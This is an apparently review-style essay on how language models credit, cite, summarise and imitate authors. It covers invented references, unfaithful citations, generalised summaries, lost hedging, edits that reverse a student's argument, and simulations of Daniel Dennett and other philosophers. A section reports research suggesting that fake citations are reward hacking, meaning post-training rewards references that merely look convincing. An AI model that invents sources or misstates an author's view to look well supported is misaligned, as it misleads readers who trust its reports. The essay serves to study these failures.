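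A fair test of how models credit critics of AI has to match them with other authors on race and gender as well as fame. Several of the best-known critics are women, and Timnit Gebru is Black. A model might credit her less often than an equally famous white man because of her race or gender rather than her opinions.

People also give too much credit to famous names. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, a letter in Nature Machine Intelligence, Radu and Rocher (2026) describe authors who cite well-known figures and overlook the original sources. These authors credit the wrong person for the idea and show that they don't know the field very well.

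### Passages from novels

In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) asked three models who had written 400-word passages, which contain more of an author's style than a thirty-word quotation. The passages came from the ten most popular books of one month on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The researchers checked up to 162 answers per book by hand. The models, Llama 2 13B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 7B, were small and are now very old.

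Mixtral did best of the three models tested in a 2024 preprint by Adewumi and colleagues, with an average accuracy of 72%. It credited all 162 sampled passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to Jane Austen. For *Roderick Random*, by the eighteenth-century novelist Tobias Smollett, it named Smollett 17 times, someone else 141 times and nobody 4 times. All three models did badly on all three Smollett novels in the test.

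Adewumi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of times a book's title appears in Wikipedia, not with downloads. Mixtral almost always recognised *Crime and Punishment* but did worse on Smollett's novels, although each of them had more downloads. That makes sense if the model learns who wrote a book mainly from text that mentions the book. Models could also fail to recognise the work of a scholar whom many people read but few write about.

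They also propose a score that penalises a wrong name more than an admission of ignorance, the Simple Hallucination Index:

SHI = o/(o + u) × (1 − c/t)

Here c is the number of passages credited correctly, o the number credited to someone else, u the number with no author given, and t the total. A lower score is better. For Mixtral on *Roderick Random* the score is 141/145 × (1 − 17/162), or 0.87. Gemma never recognised Smollett in another of his novels, *Ferdinand Count Fathom*, but scored 0.25 because it gave no author for 121 of the 162 passages. Mixtral recognised Smollett in 23 passages of that book but scored 0.83 because it named the wrong person in 134.

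This is a reasonable way to score attribution, because a wrong name, unlike a blank, misleads the reader. Adewumi and colleagues' argument for the index is weaker. They cite its almost perfect negative correlation with Mixtral's accuracy, −0.9996, as a sign that it works. But Mixtral hardly ever left a passage uncredited, and when u is zero the formula reduces to one minus accuracy, so a correlation close to −1 was inevitable.

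### When the model has the text

Supplying the source removes most of these errors. When the prompt included the quotation and its correct author, GPT-5.1 failed to name that author only about 4% of the time in the race-and-gender set. Llama 4 Maverick still failed for 15.1% of quotations from white men and 25.6% of those from Black women.

Errors persist even when a model is given the source text, because it still predicts each word from both that text and its training, and its answer can mix the two. It generates author names and citation numbers the same way, so it can get them wrong even when they appear in the supplied text. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a bibliographic database doesn't solve the problem, since the model may corrupt the records as it processes them.

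Labeling a source's author as human or as a language model can change which source a model credits. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the original GPT-4) a question and a set of retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer and cite the passages they used. In some runs, the researchers labeled each passage as written by a human or a language model, and they could swap the labels without changing the text.

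All three models favoured passages labelled as human-written, whether or not the label was true. In the cleanest comparison, people had written every passage. There, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations were to the right passage when it was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, compared with 45.7% when the labels were reversed. GPT-4's figure fell less, from 69.1% to 65.8%. Across the experiments, adding authorship labels changed the quality of citations by 3 to 18%.

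Abolghasemi and colleagues' design would suit a study of AI critics well, though they did not vary the authors' opinions. A researcher could keep the passage fixed, change the named author from a critic of AI to an AI executive, and see whether that changes how often the model cites it.

A model can also cite the right document without having used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. (Here "faithful" describes how the model produced the answer, not how accurately it represents an author.) A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, find a supplied page that agrees, and cite it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same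 answer without the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

A finished answer doesn't show whether the model used the source it cites, so researchers tested this with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with sources. The model answered questions from a standard set using five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a phrase it had backed with a citation, such as "Carl Weathers" in answer to who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, added it to the end of an unrelated document, and asked again. In one case the model cited a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address as a source for the casting of *Rocky*.

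When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited 12% of the random documents into which Wallat and colleagues had pasted it. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The 12% is the most convincing evidence of unfaithful citation, because the other documents were on the right subject and, with the right name added, could pass for real evidence. Wallat and colleagues overstate the result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because the percentages describe planted documents. The model's ordinary citations could be more faithful.

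Still, the distinction matters for accounts of a scholar's views. Suppose a search tool finds the 2024 interview in which Bender says that "parrot" was not the ideal noun. The model might write the popular version of her argument from its training and cite the interview for it. This does no harm where the interview agrees with the popular version, but if she has changed her mind, the citation makes an old account look up to date.

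### Invented references in current models

References allow a more detailed test of credit because the title, authors, journal and year can each be wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites the best-known early figures, from short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, often by putting real researchers' names on titles that didn't exist.

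Models without a search tool still invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it. They searched four indexes for every title the models supplied. The five models from 2026 invented the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%.

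When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right list of authors only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had made up the others. Finding a paper and naming its authors seem to be separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers equally often, in about 77% of responses, but Opus named their authors correctly 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 28.7%.

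Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references. The models had to give complete references without searching, so the rates may differ when people ask in more ordinary ways.

Newer models do not always cite more cautiously, either. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that, without internet access, models released in 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba cited far more than the same companies' 2025 models, and produced more fake citations per answer. It conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so the models keep citing even when they can't search.

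*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues more broadly that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, and that an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check. It proposes comparing how models answer questions about obscure but real papers with how they answer questions that have no correct reference. If models invent references only because they can't recall the real ones, they should behave about the same in both cases. Both explanations are still hypotheses, but if they are right, better recall alone won't stop models from inventing references.

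The rates are much lower with search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses, depending on the system, did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed. A few may have been real, because the archive misses some pages.

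"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse as a group than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. Google's agent accounted for the difference, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. These ten systems date from 2024 and 2025. In another test, on 32 academic and professional fields, between 4% and 9% of the links from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were dead, including links to real pages that had since disappeared.

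Most of this is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave those three models a small program that tests links, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model. But a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence, as happened with the real case in the Delaware brief.

It is harder to assess how accurately models quote from supplied text, since few studies measure this directly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) did so in a project on education plans for individual pupils. Models read interview transcripts and extracted parents' concerns, each with a quotation. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted word for word 95.0% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 46.9% of the time, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. The test used just ten transcripts, and the instructions asked for the parent's own words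 without saying that they must be exact. Even so, a journalist who asks a model for quotations from an interview would be unwise to print them unchecked.

### The right name on the wrong argument

AttriBench scores only names, so it would not penalize a chatbot for crediting "AI just repeats its training data" to Bender and her three co-authors. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether a real paper supported the passage that cited it, so they would also accept that sentence followed by a correct reference to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

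*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models represent the argument itself faithfully. Models made clinical claims and backed them with quotations, and a judge model (a language model that scores another's output) decided whether the quotations supported the claims. The judge considered only quotations that matched their source word for word. It found support for 99.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims by a lenient standard, but only 37.8% by a strict one. The strict figure fell from 59.3% for claims of under 25 words to 28.1% for those of 35 words or more, so quotations were less likely to cover sentences that claimed more.

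The judge can make mistakes, and results from medicine may not carry over to philosophy. But a model could easily do the same with Bender's work. It could quote "without any reference to meaning" exactly, name all four authors, and use the phrase as evidence that they think language models are useless, a claim the quoted sentence doesn't support.

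## Experiments on summarising and rewriting an author's argument

A language model given an author's text can name her correctly, quote her exactly, and still misstate her argument. Researchers have studied this mostly with scientific abstracts and student essays, which are easier to check than philosophy because a reader can compare the output with the source line by line.

### From a sample to a general claim

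Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading journals and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. Coders marked whether each original text and each summary contained a generalised conclusion. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category with no indication of how much of the category it covered ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

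One of their examples comes from a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk". By changing the past tense to the present, the summary extends the finding from the women in the study to all women with that history. It also turns an association into a cause, a change the coding scheme doesn't record.

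The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The second column shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one after a plain request. The third shows how many did when the request included "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
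| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect post-training is the cause, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, broad statements. They note that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview, so its training may have been less complete. Their explanation is only a guess, and the versions differed in other ways too. The researchers reached some models through a website and others through a programming interface, where they could control the randomness of the output.

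They also report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and recommend Claude for summarising science. This recommendation is less well supported than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41, yet they count only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different from the abstracts. Both models' summaries had about twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts.

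Asking models for accuracy backfired, roughly doubling the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved when asked for accuracy, so any explanation must also account for models that respond in the opposite way.

The comparison with people used *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new articles for clinicians. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same 100 articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is easy to misread, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 of 100 human summaries contained a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 40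 to 60. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76 summaries in 100. That would be a large difference but less than a doubling, whereas the paper's abstract says "nearly five times more likely".

*Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard. Specialists write it for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures departures from the wording of an abstract, which is the most cautious part of a scientific paper. Researchers generalise freely in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. On this view, changing "reduced" to "reduces" may be a reasonable inference. This is a good objection to calling every such change an exaggeration of the evidence, but a weaker one to calling it unfaithful, because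 a reader who asks what the researchers concluded wants to know how strong a claim they were willing to make.

A later experiment, reported in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial explanation. In it, 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated findings worded in different ways. Laypeople took unquantified claims such as "statins reduce the risk" to apply more broadly than most scientists did, and found them more credible. The models' ratings were higher still. A model that associates this wording with strong evidence might use it more readily, though rating a sentence is a different task from writing one.

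### Newer models and lost hedges

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment with the same coding scheme on models from 2026. The nearest test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concerns certainty instead of scope. It gave models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and asked for either a paraphrase or a version for The New York Times. It also used 800 sentences from radiology reports. One radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease, and a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, stated this as fact.

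A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases of scientific findings expressed a different degree of certainty from the source. For the newspaper versions, the figure reached 75%. Human-written news stories about the same findings differed from the source in 23.9% of cases, though their writers worked under different conditions.

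The 129 people who checked a sample of the judge's work agreed only weakly about which sentence sounded more certain, so some of the measured changes are probably noise. But noise should push judgements in both directions about equally, and most of the five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The imbalance was larger when models worked on whole abstracts, where they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

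Larger models made these errors too, but not all in the same direction. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of them and raised it in 31.7%. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% and raised it in only 15.1%, so on this task it understated findings about twice as often as it exaggerated them.

The two experiments also produced conflicting results on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Peters and Chin-Yee advise lowering it, because the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made distortion worse, mostly by adding certainty. The models and measures differ, so each result could be right for its own case, but a user can't rely on a low temperature to prevent distortion.

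Instructions worked better in the 2026 experiment. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Together, the three instructions cut the share of distorted paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%, and of distorted news versions from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. Individual authors would benefit less than that balance suggests, since about 40% of the rewrites still raised or lowered the certainty of the original.

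Paraphrasing a text repeatedly can distort it more than paraphrasing it once. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it made 20% of them more certain on the first pass. After it had paraphrased its own output four more times, 40% were more certain than the originals. A scholar's argument may go through a similar chain if a model summarises a paper, a blogger asks another model to tidy the summary, and a search tool then retrieves the blog post.

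Language models may already be reducing hedging in published science. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 per thousand words in machine learning abstracts before the spread of language models to 1.45 afterwards. The drop is consistent with researchers using models to write, but writing habits in a fast-growing field could also have changed on their own.

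### How an edit changes a thesis

Unlike a summary, which has to leave something out, a grammar correction should not change the argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied both people who wrote with a model's help and models that edited finished essays.

In the first study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it generate much of their text. A judge model classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among those without access.

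The "nearly 70%" in the paper's abstract is this 68.9% relative increase in neutral essays, not the share of essays that were neutral or of writers who changed their minds. If 30 in 100 essays were neutral without a model, the increase would make it about 51 in 100. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because access to the model was random but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been happier to let it write. Classifying the finished essay can't show whether a writer's opinion was suppressed or never existed. The heavy users did report that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were as satisfied with them as everyone else.

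The editing study avoids that problem because the students had already written down what they thought. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert, so Abdulhai and colleagues could give the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compare the results with the students' own revisions. They asked the models for changes ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections.

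To measure changes in meaning, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in varied directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and in roughly the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models produced large shifts and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, which removed much of the first person.

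An embedding reflects style as well as content, so a large change in an essay's embedding doesn't prove that its thesis changed. The examples are more persuasive. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps" the country was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

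The edit reverses the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion. It drops "perhaps", which makes the conclusion firmer, and adds a condition under which the student would supposedly welcome the cars. Some of the new material could have come from the expert's comments, which dealt with content as well as grammar. But the comments can't explain the general pattern, because the models changed the essays even more when they weren't given comments.

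A model can do this because it usually edits a passage by writing it again, drawing on its training as well as the draft. It keeps an unusual phrase only if the draft influences it more than the familiar ways of ending the sentence. "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" is a far more common sort of phrase than the student's, and once the model has written it, the rest of the sentence has to follow from it.

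Post-training may add to the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models learn to write what most people will rate highly, which rewards generally convincing prose over prose that preserves one person's meaning. A model might then remove a hesitant "perhaps" as if it were a flaw. The experiments don't establish this, since they don't include the same models without post-training.

In a qualitative reading, Abdulhai and colleagues found that the edits tended to move essays towards supporting self-driving cars. In one essay, a student listed four objections to the cars before supporting them. GPT-5 mini kept that conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. Self-driving cars are an AI technology, so models may weaken other criticism of AI in a similar way. But the essays cover only one subject, so they don't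 show whether the models would also shift essays towards supporting nuclear power or school uniforms.

### Stronger and weaker in the same summary

A summary can misrepresent a scholar's argument by making it stronger or weaker. For example, a commenter attributed to Bender and Koller the claim that a certain sum is beyond "any pure LM". If a summary drops "pure", the claim becomes stronger and easier to attack, because it then covers ChatGPT and looks plainly refuted. A summary could also weaken Bender's view, as described by UCLA Library, that robot lawyers and therapists "present unacceptable risks". In a constructed example, a model might write that "Bender raises important questions about when chatbots are appropriate", which leaves readers little to disagree with.

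A summary could contain both errors, and a reader would then think that Bender is wrong about arithmetic and undecided about therapy. A test that measured only the average strength of the claims might still show no change.

The coding scheme from the 2025 experiment would also miss a lot in philosophy. The parrots paper's definition is already in the present tense and describes language models as a class, so Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would have marked the original as generalised. Philosophers more often limit a claim with a word like "pure" or a condition stated two pages earlier.

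*Stance Drift* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether models keep a speaker's position. It tested nine models on debate speeches with five possible stances, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Random guessing would preserve the stance 20% of the time, and no model preserved it more than 70% of the time with default settings. GPT-5.4 scored 59.3% with default settings and 77.5% with more reasoning and a prompt to reflect in the third person.

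Models usually preserved moderate positions least often. GPT-5.4 preserved plain agreement in only 14.7% of cases and plain disagreement in 13.6%. The success rate doesn't show whether a lost "agree" became "neutral" or "agree strongly". Either way, models seem more likely to misrepresent a scholar who accepts half of an argument than one who rejects it outright. Llama 4 Maverick was much more even and preserved every stance in at least 51.5% of cases, so this weakness is avoidable.

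### Improving an argument without being asked

No published experiment seems to directly test substitution through steelmanning, in which a model asked what an author argued reports a better argument instead. Such an experiment would give models a text with a known weak point, ask only for a report, and check whether the report had repaired the weakness. The phrase "any model of the world" in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper would make a good test, since adding the word "complete" would be a repair.

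Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked several older models to improve short argumentative texts and student essays. The rewritten versions scored higher for persuasiveness and coherence, although language models gave the scores. The best model, a version of Llama 3.1, mostly merged and reworded existing sentences and seldom added or deleted whole ones. That would make substitution hard to spot, because the improved argument would have much the same outline as the original.

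But these models were doing what the researchers asked. The self-driving car essay comes closest to showing a model improving an argument without being asked. Claude Haiku added a condition under which America would be ready to the student's conclusion, though nobody had requested one. This is substitution by the definition used here, because a softened argument now stands under the student's name. It is a weak steelman, however, because the new reason contradicts the conclusion.

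A model might also replace an argument because it treats the original as mistaken. Belem and colleagues tested a related possibility. They had each model agree or disagree with the scientific claims, then checked whether its answers predicted which claims it made more or less certain, and found no meaningful relationship. This is some evidence against the idea that models change a text to fit their own views, but most readers have no stake in a finding about memory in mice. Models may behave differently with a claim that language models understand nothing.

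*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests how models turn data into sentences when some of the data contradicts common knowledge. One version of the prompt warns the models of this and tells them to express every claim without correcting it. A researcher could adapt this design by replacing the data with passages from scholars whose arguments models tend to reject, then asking people who know the scholars' work whether the models reported the argument in the passage. Comparing results with and without the warning would show whether models can report an argument faithfully but don't do so by default.

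### How often people misrepresent each other

Scholars misrepresent one another too, so a model's errors need a human baseline. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, built the largest one. They extracted about 13 million sentence pairs from academic papers, matching each sentence that reports an earlier finding with the closest sentence in the cited paper. A trained model scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims).

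Most scores were close to 3.5. The scores don't measure an error rate, because a pair can score low even when the citing author hasn't misrepresented the source. In one example, two sentences about the limits of a brain-scanning method score 2.8 because they focus on different ones. The method also favours the citing author by assuming that she meant the closest sentence in the source.

Scores were higher when authors cited recent work, work in their own field or papers that anyone could read for free, and lower when a paper's first author was more senior. Chen and colleagues also found what they call a telephone effect. Authors who cited both an original paper and a later paper that had reported it loosely described the original more loosely themselves.

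In an example that did not involve language models, a 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital patients had over 600 citations by 2017. Many of them treated it as evidence that opioids were safe to prescribe, and fewer than 20% mentioned that it only concerned patients in hospital. Omitting this qualification contributed to a mistaken belief that the risk of addiction was low.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Cobb and others checked 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals against the research they cited. About 19% of the claims omitted a crucial nuance or misrepresented the research altogether.

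The sociologist Andrew Abbott did a similar check on his own work and published it in 2010 as *Varieties of Ignorance*. He found 105 articles from 2008 that cited one of his books. According to a blog post by Thomson, 12 of them (11%) cited it for something he hadn't said. Another 42 only named it in a list of very different works, where there was little to get wrong. Leaving those out would raise the rate to roughly 19%. This figure is uncertain because the categories in Thomson's account add up to more than 105, so they must overlap. Abbott blamed careless reading, reliance on other people's summaries, and guesswork.

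Thomson wrote the post after finding her own work cited for a view she had opposed in almost everything she had written on the topic. A friend of hers examined a doctoral thesis that credited the friend with work on a subject she had never written about. When the friend pointed this out, the candidate told her that she didn't know what she was talking about.

Research on distorted summaries has itself been misreported. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". But the comparison with experts covered 600 summaries of medical articles and didn't include Llama. Abdulhai and colleagues, who also studied peer reviews at an AI conference, overstated one of their own results. They write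 in their abstract that scores in model-written reviews were "a full point higher" than those in human ones, but the averages in the paper are 4.43 and 4.13.

None of these human rates is directly comparable with the rates for models. Cobb's 19% counts serious misreadings of whole findings, while Belem's 50% includes slight changes in how sure a sentence sounds. The fairest comparisons come from the experiments with *Journal Watch* and the student essays, where people and models worked on the same texts. In both, people stayed closer to the original than models did. But those people were medical specialists and the students who wrote the essays, whereas most people who explain a scholar's views to strangers are neither specialists in the subject nor the author of the work.

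Models also learn human errors. Abbott found that the relevant Wikipedia entry relied on the approach his book had criticised. A model that learned about the book from that entry could credit him with the view he argued against, even if it summarised the entry perfectly.

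## Simulations of individual philosophers

Readers can check a model's summary against the original text. But people also ask models what an author would say about a question she may never have discussed in print, and only she can check that answer. The best-known experiment on such simulations included the philosopher being simulated.

### Passing for Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, built a language model of Daniel Dennett, who wrote mostly about consciousness, belief and free will. Unlike the writers in Grammarly's Expert Review, Dennett knew about the imitation and helped with it by supplying his works in digital form. In March 2022 the researchers used 15 books and 269 articles to fine-tune GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen texts to make its output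 more like them. GPT-3 is now very old, and it lacked the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions on subjects such as God, the self and animal suffering. The researchers put the same questions to the model in the form of an interview and collected four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality. Participants saw the five answers to each question in random order and guessed which was Dennett's, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it resembled what Dennett might say, except that ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of him, rated its resemblance to what "a real human philosopher" might say.

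| Participants | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 readers of a philosophy blog | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 ordinary participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right. They got 51%, and a superficial clue helped them reach even that. The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, where Dennett wrote "Dave" and "Jerry" and the model mostly used surnames. On the other eight questions they averaged 44%.

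The design favoured the model in one respect, because it had four attempts at every question and a single convincing answer could mislead an expert. The ratings were less impressive, since the experts placed the average machine answer closer to "a little like what Dennett might say" than to "somewhat like".

An answer that passes for Dennett's may still fail to state his view. One question was whether anyone could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none "because they aren't able to act on them", and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked his answer, while 11 picked a machine-generated answer that said some existing robots have beliefs and desires and cited the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT.

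The experts had a reason, since Dennett's early work seems to invite a generous attitude to machine beliefs, and several respondents later said that his real answer fit poorly with it. Dennett then told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence saying he still held that chess computers are very limited agents, and that one can predict their moves by attributing beliefs and desires to them. So the machine answer may be a fair extrapolation from his books. But printing it as his reply would have reported a yes where he had said no, and nobody could have discovered the error from the books alone.

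Readers who don't know an author are much easier to fool. One machine answer called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts rated this answer 1.20 out of 5, tied for the lowest rating. Ordinary participants gave it 3.59 for sounding like a real philosopher, higher than their average for Dennett's own answers. People who ask a chatbot about Dennett instead of reading him are mostly in the same position as the ordinary participants.

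Schwitzgebel and colleagues give much the same warning, saying that their model did not reliably represent Daniel Dennett's views. They also checked it for copying, and its answers shared only 21 strings of six or more words with his works, nearly all of them stock phrases. The model was therefore composing new sentences, and a reader who doubted one could not have checked it against a passage in his work.

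### Guessing a philosopher's views from her profile

The model that imitated Dennett was trained on about three million tokens (words or parts of words) of his prose. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave models far less information about each philosopher. They had models answer the PhilPapers survey, which asks philosophers for their positions on 100 questions, as each of 277 professional philosophers who had profiles on the website PhilPeople and whose own survey answers were public. The prompt said where the philosopher worked, where and when they got their PhD, and listed up to five specialisations and eight further interests. It did not include their name or anything they had written.

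Using models in place of survey respondents is called "silicon sampling". Shi and Haupt tried it with seven models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B) and a fine-tuned version of Llama.

Shi and Haupt scored the answers from 0 ("reject") through 0.5 ("agnostic") to 1 ("accept"). They measured disagreement by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean answer. The variance on a typical question was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 (GPT-5.1) and 0.043 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) for the models. On ten of the questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher.

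Their other main finding is over-correlation, which means that simulated answers to different questions are more strongly correlated than real ones. Suppose ten philosophers are asked whether the mind is physical and whether there is a God. Five are physicalists, and all but one of them are atheists. The other five are not physicalists, and all but one of them are theists. A model that has learned the general tendency and predicts the most likely answer for each person will miss both exceptions.

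| Combination of views | Real philosophers | Simulated philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist and atheist | 4 | 5 |
| Physicalist and theist | 1 | 0 |
| Not a physicalist, atheist | 1 | 0 |
| Not a physicalist, theist | 4 | 5 |

A correlation of 0 means that knowing one answer doesn't help in guessing the other, and a correlation of 1 means that one answer determines the other. With five people on each side of both questions, the correlation is the product of the sizes of the two regular groups (atheists who accept physicalism and theists who reject it) minus the product of the sizes of the two exceptional groups, all divided by 25. For the real philosophers that is (4 × 4 − 1 × 1)/25, or 0.6. For the simulated ones it is (5 × 5 − 0 × 0)/25, or 1. The model still gets the number of atheists right, five out of ten, and it is right about eight of the ten people. It is wrong only about the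 physicalist who believes in God and the atheist who rejects physicalism, whose views a reader would find hardest to guess without help.

For one of their two measures of over-correlation, Shi and Haupt correlated about 40 features of the profiles with the positions in the survey. The strongest correlation among the real philosophers was 0.57 in the sample of 277 and 0.29 in the full PhilPapers survey of 1,785. In GPT-5.1's simulated answers, the correlation between specialising in philosophy of biology and holding that personal identity is a biological matter reached 0.93.

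Between 13% and 18% of the models' correlations were statistically significant, compared with about 5% for the real philosophers, which is the rate expected by chance. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the philosophers had skipped 81% of the questions. That left about 53 answers to each question, which made any real correlations harder to detect.

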